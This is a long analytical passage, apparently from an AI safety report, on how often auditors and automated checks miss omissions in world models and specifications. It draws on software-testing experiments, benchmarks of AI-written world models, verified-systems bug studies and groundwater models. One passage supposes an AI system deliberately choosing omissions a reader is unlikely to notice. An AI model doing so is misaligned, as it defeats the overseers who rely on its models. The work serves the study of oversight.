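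Participants who could read the formula corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than those who saw the black box. For the two-bathroom apartment, the size of the correction didn't differ reliably, but the final estimates of participants who could read the formula were further from the real selling price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to a tenth, gave the same results.

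Participants who saw the two-feature formula understood it well enough to predict the model's prices better than any other group, but this didn't lead them to ask what the formula left out. In the pneumonia project, a reader could spot the asthma rule because it lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, when asthma should raise it. The apartment formula raised the price for each additional bathroom, as a reader would expect, so it looked reasonable until someone applied it to an unusual apartment.

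On the two-bathroom apartment, people with no model came closer to the real price than people who had one, whether or not the model's users could read its formula. This gives some support to the idea that concrete cases reveal what a model lacks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the model's users were *anchoring*, or starting from the number they were given and adjusting it too little. On the ten ordinary apartments, however, people without a model did worse than those with one. A panel that judges decisions without looking at the model might therefore catch a few unusual errors but make more ordinary ones. The comparison on unusual cases also depends on a single apartment, because the invented one had no true price.

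The next two experiments suggest why seeing the formula got in the way. In the third, participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model, then saw the model and could revise their estimates. Those who could read the formula were better at correcting its mistakes than in the first two experiments. The researchers think participants may have noticed the odd combinations of rooms because they looked at the apartments before they had many coefficients to attend to.

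This follows the same sequence as listing hazards before opening a model, and the result is encouraging. The evidence is weaker than a randomized comparison would provide, because the researchers compared one experiment with earlier ones that differed in other ways. For example, participants practised on three apartments instead of ten, and the unusual apartments no longer always came last.

The fourth experiment did make a direct comparison. Some participants saw extra text that pointed out when an apartment had a peculiar layout. Without the text, people who could read the formula again corrected the model's mistakes less than people with the black box did. With the text, the difference nearly disappeared.

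The warning didn't explain what was wrong with the formula. A program could produce such a warning by checking whether a new case resembles the data used to build the model, even if no one knows what the model has left out. In Washington, this check would have flagged chloramine, since the 1998 and 1999 lead results all came from chlorinated water. It would also have flagged every other change the utility had never tried, most of which may have been harmless.

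People who could read all eight coefficients of the larger formula were worse at predicting the model's prices, and less accurate on ordinary apartments, than the other groups with a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this only after the fact, so it needs confirming, but eight coefficients is very few compared with the thousands of terms in the hospital readmission model.

The participants weren't auditors. In the first two experiments they were paid a flat $2.50 to price apartments and weren't instructed to look for flaws. An expert who spends weeks on a model should do better than someone who glances at it between estimates. The results therefore apply better to people who use an inspectable model than to people employed to inspect one. The experiments also give little reason to think that openness makes people overconfident. In the first, people who saw the two-feature formula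 were a quarter of a point more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature black box. In the second, there was no reliable difference.

### Reading a program or running it

Software allows a more direct comparison between inspecting something and observing what it does, because people can read a program or run it. They can also be trained to look for faults, which makes the task more like an audit. Basili and Selby (1985) had 74 people try both approaches in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*.

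The researchers ran three trials between 1982 and 1984. The first two involved 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland, and the last involved 32 professionals from NASA and a software contractor, with an average of ten years' experience. The trials used four programs of 145 to 365 lines: a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list-handling routines, and a database of references. The programs contained 34 known faults in total. Their programmers had made many of these during development, and the researchers had planted others. Each person used three techniques, each on a different program.

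- In *code reading*, a person works out what each part of the source code does, combines the parts into a description of the whole program, and compares that with the specification. She never runs the program.
- In *functional testing*, she chooses inputs from the specification, runs the program on them, and checks the output. She never sees the code.
- In *structural testing*, she reads the code and chooses inputs that make every statement run at least once. She sees the specification only afterwards, when she has to judge the output.

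"Specification" here means a description of everything the program should do, which is much broader than a safety specification.

Basili and Selby counted 24 faults of *commission*, where the code was wrong, and 10 faults of *omission*, where the programmer had left something out. For example, the plotting routine didn't process points with negative *y*-values, so they never appeared on the graph, and the database never checked whether two records had the same key. The figures below are the average share of faults that people found across all three trials.

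| | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults of omission | 56% | 61% | 39% |
| Faults of commission | 54% | 54% | 44% |

Code readers found missing code about as often as they found wrong code. They found it nearly as often as functional testers did, and the five-point gap was not statistically significant. This contradicts the simple claim that inspection can't find omissions. The 56% detection rate is also far above the 10% in the clean-audit example.

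Structural testers found significantly fewer omissions than either of the other groups. In 44% of cases, they found none in the program they were testing. Basili and Selby say this is to be expected, because someone who derives tests from existing code has no reason to test a part that was never written. Structural testers also found fewer faults of commission, but they trailed the average of the other techniques by only about 10 points, compared with 19 for omissions.

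The specification, a separate document that describes what the program should do, probably explains much of the difference. Code readers compare the program with it, so missing code shows up as a requirement with nothing to match it. Functional testers also choose their inputs from the specification, while structural testers choose their tests using only the code.

An auditor of a world model could work like either a structural tester or a code reader. If she checks each equation against data, she is working like a structural tester, because the model determines what she checks. If she has an independent account of how the system behaves, she can work like a code reader and find omissions by comparing the model with that account. Dalrymple and colleagues' Level 2, where people test machine-generated models against models from the scientific literature, would give her such an account. In that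 case, 56% might not be absurdly optimistic for mechanisms that the literature describes.

These trials don't show that she could find omissions that the literature shares. Basili and Selby studied only faults in the source code, not faults in the requirements or specifications, so reviewers got no credit for noticing a feature that the specification's writer had forgotten. For Washington's water in 2000, the specification would have been the textbook account of lead chemistry, which omitted the role of Pb(IV).

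The percentages also cover only known faults, so participants weren't marked down for missing any that no one had noticed. Real audits may miss more than 44% of omissions, because the omissions that are hardest to notice are also the least likely to be known. This limitation applies to testing as well as to reading.

Testers who ran the program also missed faults. Across functional and structural testing, their inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the output, but they noticed only 70% of those. Functional testers failed to report 16% of the faults of omission even though their own output showed them, and structural testers failed to report 21%. Someone who plots a point below the axis and gets a graph without it still has to notice that the point is missing. Reviewing a decision after its effects appear likewise depends on someone measuring the right quantity and someone looking at the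 measurements.

Each of the 34 faults could appear in the output, given the right input, so the programs are a better guide to omitted causes than to omitted effects. A program's tester knows to look at the output, whereas Washington's planners could have monitored the pathogens and by-products indefinitely without learning anything about lead. A program can also fail and be run again without harming anyone.

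Across all kinds of faults, the professionals found 16 percentage points more of a program's faults by code reading than with the other techniques, and about 1.5 more faults per hour. They had mainly used functional testing in their work, and the programs had no comments. Among the students, one trial showed no difference between reading and functional testing, and the other showed no difference among the three techniques. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory concluded in *A comparison of software verification techniques* that code reading finds the most errors at the lowest cost. That report probably describes the same professional trial, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

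The results also depend heavily on the reviewer. Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012) point out in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* that most empirical studies of such techniques involve no human participants, and so ignore the effect of the tester. In Basili and Selby's trials, individuals found anywhere from none of a program's faults to all of them, and years of experience correlated only weakly with the number found.

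A developer could hire several auditors. If each catches 56% of omissions and their misses are independent, two would catch 81% between them and three would catch 91%. But auditors who learned from the same textbooks will tend to miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller. A second auditor who came from another field or worked from a different account of the system would probably add more than one with the same training.

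A world model would also be much larger than these programs. A reader can keep a few hundred lines in mind, and Basili and Selby's participants spent about three hours on each program. Nobody was trying to deceive the participants, either. The programmers had made ordinary mistakes, and the planted faults were meant to be typical. If an AI system writes the world model and benefits from leaving something out, it might choose omissions that a reader is unlikely to notice. These trials did not measure how often a reader would catch such omissions.

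### How much reviewers think they have found

After each session, Basili and Selby asked the professionals in their study what share of the program's faults they thought they had found. On average, the professionals estimated 75% but had found 50%.

This is about as close as these experiments come to measuring an auditor's overconfidence. Suppose, as before, that 30% of models contain a misstatement and 30% contain an undeclared omission. An auditor who catches half of each can be about 68% confident that a model she passes has neither. If she wrongly believes she catches three quarters, she will say 82%. Both figures are only illustrative, because they assume that a fault in a world model is as easy to catch as a fault in a short program.

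People other than programmers show this kind of overconfidence too. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people decided which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, rather than the 99% those odds imply. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. The researchers then gave a new group a 20-minute lecture on probability and urged them to match their odds to their accuracy. They gave high odds less often than the first group, but when they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, they were still right only 83% of the time.

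Slovic and colleagues think a key reason is that people don't realise how far their knowledge rests on shaky assumptions. This would especially affect auditors, because the assumption that nothing outside the model matters is seldom written down. But we can't tell from a quiz about causes of death how strong the effect would be in an audit. Professionals who regularly learn whether they were right may also do better.

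The record for experts is mixed at best. In a 1976 study that Slovic and colleagues cite, seven well-known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, all seven would miss about once in 128 tries. But they were all judging the same embankment and may all have relied on the same theory, so the seven misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

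Engineers who build large risk models have had similar trouble. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of a reactor core melting. A committee that reviewed the study in 1978 was certain that it had understated its margins of error, but couldn't say by how much. The committee blamed inadequate data and poor statistics, among other things, so its criticism wasn't only about missing mechanisms.

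None of this shows that people who inspect are more overconfident than people who observe. In the software trials, code readers' estimates of their own success followed their actual success most closely, with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.57 for structural testers and no correlation for functional testers. Code readers could therefore tell fairly well whether they had searched a program thoroughly, but functional testers, who had run the program and seen it work, could not. Basili and Selby don't give the average estimates for each technique, so code readers may still have overestimated their success by as much as the others did.

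## Benchmark tests: what AI-written world models leave out

People wrote the programs and diagrams in those experiments, but an auditor may have to check a world model written by a language model. An AI system may need a new world model for each situation it faces, such as a hotel robot seating a dinner party, and people can't write every one by hand. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write them instead.

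Each language model received a written description of a situation and a template to fill in for a *partially observable stochastic game*. The template lists the players (people or AI systems), the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probability that a combination of actions leads from one state to another, and what each player can observe. The language model returned a structured text file or a short Python program, which a planning program could use to search for the best action.

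The benchmark has 44 scenarios. Ten are toy cases with hand-written world models, which the researchers used to test their scoring. The others are nine games with known rules, 11 open-ended situations such as dividing scarce resources, and 14 situations where the right action depends on local customs. Five language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash) produced 410 first attempts, which the researchers scored in three ways.

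- A mechanical audit checked whether the world model ran and was consistent, for example whether its probabilities added up to one.
- A structural comparison matched it against a reference. *Coverage* is the share of the reference's structure that the world model reproduces, and *precision* is the share of the world model's structure that the reference supports. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, and 1 is a perfect match.
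- An automated checklist looked for elements the researchers expected and for assumptions the description didn't support.

| | Passed the mechanical audit | Mean F1 | Passed the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 134 of 135 | 0.37 | 135 of 135 |
| Open-ended situations | 104 of 135 | 0.43 | 105 of 135 |
| Cultural situations | 125 of 140 | 0.55 | at least 133 of 140 |

The F1 scores for games aren't comparable with the other two, because the references and the matching method differ.

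### Games: mostly added structure

Only 28 of the 134 valid world models of games matched the reference exactly. Precision was lower than coverage for all five language models, so they erred more by adding things than by leaving them out. In one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bid levels that the case explicitly excluded, and its world model grew to 101 states.

An invented bid is a misstatement, and an auditor who knows the rules can point to it. The games therefore mostly produced the kind of error that inspection handles well. But coverage averaged about 0.43, so the world models also failed to reproduce more than half of the reference structure. A looser comparison, which matched separate features, put coverage between 0.78 and 0.94, so the models probably included most of the features but connected them differently.

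### Open-ended situations: mostly missing structure

The pattern reversed for four of the five language models when the situation had no fixed rules. The figures cover nine of the 11 open-ended scenarios, with three attempts at each.

| | Ran, out of 27 | Coverage | Precision | Passed the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 25 |
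| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 17 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 20 |

Most of what these four wrote was supported, but they omitted most of the reference's content. Claude Opus 5 included far more of that content, but also a lot that was not in the reference.

An auditor who relied on the automated checks would have learned almost nothing about omissions. Of the 107 world models that ran, 105 passed the checklist. GPT-5.6 Sol's world models all ran and nearly all passed, but they had the lowest coverage of the five.

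Coverage measures how well a world model matches a reference description, so a score of 0.21 doesn't mean that 79% of the situation is missing. An open-ended situation can reasonably be described in several ways. The researchers derived the references from their own criteria, which no outside annotators had validated. The scoring also penalises legitimate differences in detail. In the toy cases, a hand-written world model that missed almost nothing scored only 0.53 because it divided events more finely than the reference.

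Simpler counts also point to omissions, though. Djaffal and colleagues compared the number of players in each world model with the number the reference required. The average ranged from 30% to 77% of the required number across the 11 scenarios, so many people with a stake in the decision were probably missing. The researchers also checked whether any player had a choice between actions, which a planner needs in order to compare options. All 11 of the valid world models they compared from Claude Opus 5 included such a choice, but only one of 11 from GPT-5.6 Sol did.

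In one cultural scenario, a personnel robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. For a version set in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a world model in which the robot could get from analysing evidence to taking action in two steps. For a version with a Native American setting in the United States, it wrote a chain of 16 states. The difference looks like cultural bias, though chance could explain some of it, because each setting had only one attempt and identical requests for the games also produced noticeably different world models.

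The study shows that AI-written world models of open-ended situations often lack expected elements and that automated checks pass these incomplete models. The researchers didn't ask human experts to audit the models, and an expert who knew the situation might have spotted a missing player immediately.

### How a missing person changes a safety calculation

Djaffal and colleagues did not test how these errors affect the safety quantities that a verifier would compute. A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be.

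An AI system manages bookings for a public hall. A choir has the hall on Thursdays, and a conference wants it. The safety specification allows an action only if the system could undo it the next day with a probability of at least 0.95. The world model has one player, the booking system, and two states:

- the choir has Thursdays
- the conference has Thursdays

The system can switch between these states whenever it likes. It could therefore undo the change with probability 1, and the verifier approves it.

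A second world model adds the choir as a player. Once the choir loses the hall, it looks for another, and each day there is a 40% chance that it signs a lease elsewhere and can't come back. The probability of being able to undo the change is therefore 0.6 after one day and 0.6³, or about 0.22, after three. The verifier should have rejected the change. The first world model includes the choir only as a calendar entry, so an auditor could read every line without finding a false one.

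Leaving out an action can cause the opposite error. If the world model lacked the action of giving the hall back, the computed probability would be 0 and the verifier would block a change that might be harmless. Adding an invented rule can also be dangerous. If the language model added a rule that the choir always waits a week before looking elsewhere, the computed probability of undoing the change the next day would go back to 1, but this time the mistaken assumption would be written down, where an auditor could question it.

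### Omissions in AI-written specifications

Researchers have measured omissions more precisely in software, where they can run the code. A *postcondition* is a formal statement of what must be true after code has run. A world model needs a similar statement for every action.

In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) had five language models write postconditions for 420 pieces of Python and Java code from 121 real projects. They counted a set of postconditions as correct if the original code never violated it in tests, and as complete if it also rejected every one of about 24 deliberately broken versions of that code.

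GPT-5 wrote a correct set 48% of the time and a complete one 26% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct set 63% of the time and a complete one 21% of the time. So about half of GPT-5's correct sets left out something that mattered, as did about two thirds of Claude's. An auditor who checked only for false statements would have picked Claude, even though it wrote fewer complete sets.

These language models are about a year old, and a set counted as incomplete if it missed a single broken version of the code. But the omissions mostly concerned basic behavior. Of the 50 that Zhang and Zhai inspected, 78% concerned the value the code returned, which is usually its main purpose, and another 16% concerned changes to stored data.

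Omissions were also more common in longer code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked from the code alone, 39% of its sets were complete for code under 20 lines, but 8% for code of 40 lines or more. Completeness also fell when the code depended on other parts of its project. A world model of a hospital or a city would be much longer than 40 lines, and most of its parts would depend on one another.

Some AI-written statements are true because they rule out almost nothing. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a check that a list's length is at least zero, which no program could fail. On the paper's measures, an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.63 for correctness and 0.26 for completeness.

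Verifiers can accept specifications that leave out required behavior. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a function that should switch each letter between lowercase and uppercase. The AI-written postcondition covered only lowercase input and required only that the result be some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would have satisfied it. A verifier accepted this postcondition, and also accepted an empty specification. Specifications that claim less are easier to prove, so a developer who keeps whichever version passes may end up selecting for omissions.

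*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) provides good evidence that concrete examples can expose what a formal description leaves out. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote some postconditions that passed verification but were too weak, and test cases with known answers revealed the fault. But someone had to know the right answers, and a reviewer judging a new decision before its effects appear may not know them.

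Omissions weren't always the main reason a verifier accepted something it shouldn't have. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 903 faulty C programs and descriptions of what the programs should do. Only about a quarter of the resulting specifications were faithful to the description and exposed the fault. Most of the rest failed in ways that wouldn't have certified the program, but the verifier passed a faulty program in 185 of the 2,709 attempts. The specification was too weak to catch the fault in 74 of these cases and copied the program's mistake in the other 111. The copied mistakes are misstatements, which a reader could find by comparing the specification with the description.

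### Whether AI authors leave out the same things

An auditor could ask several language models to write the same world model and look for anything that appears in only some of the drafts. How well this works depends on how often the language models omit the same things. Suppose each of three language models has a 30% chance of omitting a hazard. If the omissions are independent, all three omit it only 2.7% of the time. But suppose there is a 20% chance that every language model would omit it, and otherwise each omits it independently with a probability of 12.5%. Each still omits it 30% of the time, but all three omit it about 20% of the time, and adding more language models barely helps.

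Evidence from other tasks suggests that AI errors overlap a lot. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. They tested 48 AI-written versions, in three programming languages, on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many versions made the same geometry mistake, using the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle around them.

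Combining programs by majority vote still helped, though it removed only the mistakes they didn't share. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, compared with 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419.

The same happens with questions of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 of them was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. An auditor looking for omissions should therefore examine anything that even one draft includes, because a majority vote would delete a hazard that appears in only one. This takes more work, since she would also have to judge every invention. Fewer than half of the elements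 in Claude Opus 5's open-ended world models had support in the reference.

Better language models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate language models and among those from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. Both studies came out in the first half of 2025, before most of the language models that Djaffal and colleagues tested.

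Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, examined how well agreement and disagreement between AI authors indicate whether their work is correct. Two AI systems separately translated the same written requirements for hardware designs into formal ones. All 45 of their disagreements involved a real error, but two of their 11 agreements were also wrong. In nine further programming tasks, each with two conflicting rules, three language models resolved the conflict the same way every time.

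One of those tasks involved a gift card with a $500 limit and a $5 bonus for large payments. The instructions didn't say whether the bonus counted towards the limit. Both AI translators and all three AI programmers assumed that it did, contrary to the reference reading, and the checking system approved all three programs. These are small studies by one person. The three programmers were all versions of Claude, so a more varied group might have disagreed more. The errors were also misreadings, and authors who misread a sentence the same way won't necessarily overlook the same hazard.

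AI authors can also differ a great deal. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had language models turn clinical-trial criteria into formal rules, and found that even when the same model was given the same text twice, its two outputs agreed only 59.3% of the time. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses such variation to find unclear text. Repeated translations of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine differed for 12 of them, and after the researchers clarified the wording, each of the 12 produced a single version. This method would miss a hazard that the text never mentions, unless one of the translations happened to add it.

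None of these studies counted how often several AI authors leave the same variable out of a world model, so the 20% in the example above could be far too high or too low. Like human auditors with the same training, AI authors that learned from the same texts probably share at least the gaps in those texts.

Comparing drafts by their structure may also be the wrong test. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared nine AI-written formal versions of ten provisions of EU law and found that structural similarity didn't predict whether they would decide cases alike. If the same is true of world models, Djaffal and colleagues' low F1 scores are a poor guide to how often a planner would choose badly. To compare decisions directly, the EU law study used a program to search for cases that two versions would decide differently, and turned some of them into short factual stories for a person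 to judge. A reviewer can then judge concrete decisions chosen to expose a gap, though agreeing with one outcome is weak evidence about the rest of the formal version.

One of Shashank's checks needs only one draft. It searches for two behaviours that satisfy the requirements and have identical histories but different outputs. If it finds such a pair, the requirements don't determine that output. The check exposed a requirement missing from the study's own reference version of a hardware design, so a tool can sometimes find an omission no one had noticed. But the check examines only the outputs that the requirements name, so it can't find an effect they omit.

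## Field records: faults found after a model or proof had been checked

A benchmark can count only the omissions that the writer of its reference thought of, but using a system can also reveal missing mechanisms that nobody anticipated. Researchers have collected such faults in verified software, groundwater models and physical measurements, all of which had passed some kind of check before anyone relied on them. The records therefore give a rough idea of how often the fault lay outside the material available to the checkers.

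### Bugs in verified distributed systems

A distributed system spreads its data over several computers, which have to stay consistent even when one crashes or the network loses a message. The protocols for this are hard to program. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had written machine-checked proofs that the code met its specification. The researchers read the code, looked for bugs known from other systems, and ran the servers on a network and file system that misbehaved in ways real ones can, for example by repeating messages or cutting a write short.

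Every such proof rests on assumptions about the code's surroundings, and these assumptions serve as a world model. One assumption is that the *shim layer* works in a certain way. This layer is a small amount of ordinary code between the verified code and the operating system that sends messages and writes to disk.

The team found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
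| Shim layer | 11 | A server wiped its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A specification didn't require that a repeated request take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build program reported success after the prover had crashed |

The team found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, despite searching specifically for them for more than eight months. This absence matters as much as the 16 bugs the team did find. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs either. A single year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a fault in verified code survives only if someone also makes a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier.

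The researchers advise against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems do far more and have many more users. In a mailing-list discussion of the study, Jones (2017) objected that even the comparison of protocol bugs is unfair. He wanted to know which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources, and the study can't answer that.

The 12 protocol bugs were only about 2% of the 555 bugs in the sample. Another 230 were in the code that stores data on a single machine and 160 were in management tools, and a proof about the protocol would not have prevented those.

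### How many were undeclared omissions

Fonseca and colleagues classified the bugs by location. Classifying them by what was wrong with the model takes some judgment, but most fit the definitions used for Washington's water.

Three of the faults were misstatements. Chapar's proof explicitly assumed reliable communication, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages, which caused two bugs. The third fault was in a test meant to check that a photo had arrived. It checked only a condition that the program had already established, so it could never fail. A careful reader could have found all three because the false claims were written down.

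Seven more faults were in Verdi's shim layer, and these count as declared omissions. University of Washington course slides from 2016 list the shim, the proof assistant, the programming language and the operating system as parts that Verdi's users have to trust.

That leaves three undeclared omissions and the three faults in the verification tools, which could have occurred even with a perfect model. One omission involved a library function that Chapar used to send messages. If a message was too large to send, the function kept its beginning and could later join it to another message, which produced requests that no client had made. The library's documentation didn't mention this.

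Another fault was in code that a program had generated from Verdi's verified code. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind and tried to catch up, the leading server crashed because one of its functions called itself so many times that it ran out of memory. The proof didn't cover how much memory the function needed.

The last undeclared omission was in IronFleet's specification, which didn't require that a repeated request take effect only once. For example, a counter might go up by two when a client asked once but the network delivered the message twice. IronFleet's code handled repeated requests correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable that feature, the code still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include this property. They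 then declared the omission in a code comment.

By this count, undeclared omissions make up 3 of the 13 faults outside the verification tools, but the count depends on how specific a declaration has to be. Verdi's developers had told users that the shim was unverified, but not that a half-written log could stop a server from restarting. If a declaration must name the mechanism, Verdi's seven shim bugs also count as undeclared omissions, and the share rises to 10 of 13.

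Even a vague declaration can help people decide where to look. The components where the bugs occurred typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for those components that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A world model of a city isn't bounded by a similarly small set of components, so declaring that "everything else is unmodelled" would help an auditor much less.

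One of their tools looks for unknown gaps in a specification by disabling random parts of the code and checking whether the result still passes verification. If it does, the specification may not require whatever the disabled part did. On three functions in IronFleet, the tool averaged 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the problem with repeated requests. This worked only because IronFleet's programmers had written code for a requirement that the specification left out. A model of Washington's water designed in 2000 would not have included code for lead dioxide, so disabling parts of it would not have revealed the omission.

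*Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (Antithesis, 2026) makes a similar point about Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but it accepts that programmers would produce far more bugs without a formal specification. It argues that code is still only as sound as the assumptions of the person or language model that writes it.

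### Random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

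One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. Fonseca and colleagues count 11 of the bugs in CompCert, so the proof hadn't made the whole compiler free of faults. But Yang and colleagues found no bugs in its middle end, the part that transforms a program after it is read and before the final instructions are produced. They found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers. According to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 was the only compiler in which the tests found no mistranslations. The team had spent about six years of processor time looking for them.

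Random testing also has omissions. jifengwu2k (2022) notes in *Paper Reading* that the test programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, among other common features. Six years of testing therefore gives no direct evidence about how CompCert handles programs with those features. Proof and testing can each find faults that the other misses, because a proof can cover programs that no tester thought to generate and testing can expose a false premise in the proof.

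The model behind a security proof for Wi-Fi left out the step in which a laptop installs its encryption key. Before sending data, the laptop and a router exchange messages to agree on this key. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that outsiders can't forge the messages. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still defeat the encryption by making the laptop install the same key twice, which reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key. The proved properties still held, but the Wi-Fi standard didn't prevent the laptop from installing the key twice.

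### Surprises in groundwater models

Unlike software engineers, who write most of the system they are trying to verify, hydrogeologists model rock and water that they can observe only at scattered points. They begin with a *conceptual model*, a description of the rock layers, the boundaries of the system, and how water enters and leaves. Then they turn this description into equations and *calibrate* the model by adjusting its parameters until it fits past measurements.

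Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, defines a *surprise* as new data that shows the conceptual model is invalid. He estimates, from data he calls limited, that surprises occur in 20–30% of model analyses. Voss's introduction to the same journal issue, *The future of hydrogeology*, puts Bredehoeft's figure at roughly 25%. This estimate suggests that it wasn't wildly pessimistic to assume, in the clean-audit example, that 30% of models contain an undeclared omission.

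But a surprise needn't involve an omission. *Model Post Audit for the Sundre Aquifer, North Dakota* compares a model's predictions with what happened later. In the model, 98–99% of the water pumped from the aquifer leaked from another aquifer above it. In fact, leakage supplied 33%, water flowing sideways through the aquifer supplied 35–53%, and the rest came from storage or bedrock. The post-audit attributes the error to an inadequate conceptual model. But the claim that almost all the water leaked from above was explicit, and someone with the right data could have tested it, so it was closer to a misstatement than to an undeclared omission. Bredehoeft's 20–30% probably includes faults of both kinds.

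Calibration often fails to reveal these faults. Bredehoeft (2003), in *From Models to Performance Assessment*, warns that analysts can often calibrate a wrong or incomplete conceptual model well enough to fit the data. As with the asthma rule, the parameters shift to make up for whatever is missing. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, use three case histories to show that different calibrations can fit the same observations. They conclude that hydrogeologists should stop calling their models "validated" or "verified".

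Ghislain de Marsily and colleagues disagreed, as Andréassian recounts. They argued that groundwater models rest essentially on the conservation of mass and on Darcy's law, which describes how water flows through porous material. They considered these principles sound, and thought that testing a model's parameters and geometry could increase confidence in it, though not ensure perfection. Their defence also shows a limit of Dalrymple and colleagues' Level 4, which uses formally verified abstractions of physical law, because a groundwater model can have the right laws and still put a layer of rock in the wrong place.

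The 20–30% estimate of how often these models are invalid could be too high or too low. Few people write papers about models that needed no correction, so someone collecting cases is more likely to hear about dramatic failures. Selection can also hide failures. i2Insights' *The strength of failing (or how I learned to love ugly babies)* (2016) says that environmental modellers report only the work that succeeded. Voss adds that hydrogeologists generally use all their existing data to select and calibrate a complex model, and rarely check it against new data. If nobody checks a model again, its errors can't produce a surprise.

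Bredehoeft still considers groundwater models useful despite surprises. He recommends collecting as much data as possible by different methods and being willing to change the conceptual model. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing* that changing the conceptual model often means rebuilding the whole numerical model, so analysts tend to keep the conceptual model they have.

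Enemark and colleagues favour developing several conceptual models in parallel and rejecting those that new data contradict. They acknowledge that in practice no set can include every plausible model. Some analysts instead choose the conceptual model that predicts the greatest impact, which resembles a sound over-approximation. But an assumption that is cautious about one kind of impact may not be cautious about another. For example, a model that assumes water leaks quickly out of an aquifer may exaggerate the fall in the water level there but understate the risk of flooding elsewhere.

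Checking several models against data can show that all of them are wrong. Enemark, Peeters and colleagues (2020) tested whether five depressions in the landscape were places where water preferentially enters the ground. The data supported this for three and were inconclusive for the fourth. For the fifth, the data ruled out every physical structure the researchers had proposed. Ranking these structures only against one another would still have put one first. The researchers also checked whether each was compatible with the data, so they learned that the whole set was missing something, though not what it was.

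### Overconfidence in physical measurements

Counts of bugs and surprises can show overconfidence only if the people who checked the systems also said how sure they were. Physicists routinely publish a measured value with an uncertainty, and later measurements show whether the uncertainty was large enough. The uncertainty has to cover possible *systematic errors*, which push every reading in the same direction, so repeating the measurement doesn't remove them. To estimate these errors, physicists have to judge what might be wrong with the experiment, which is close to what an auditor does.

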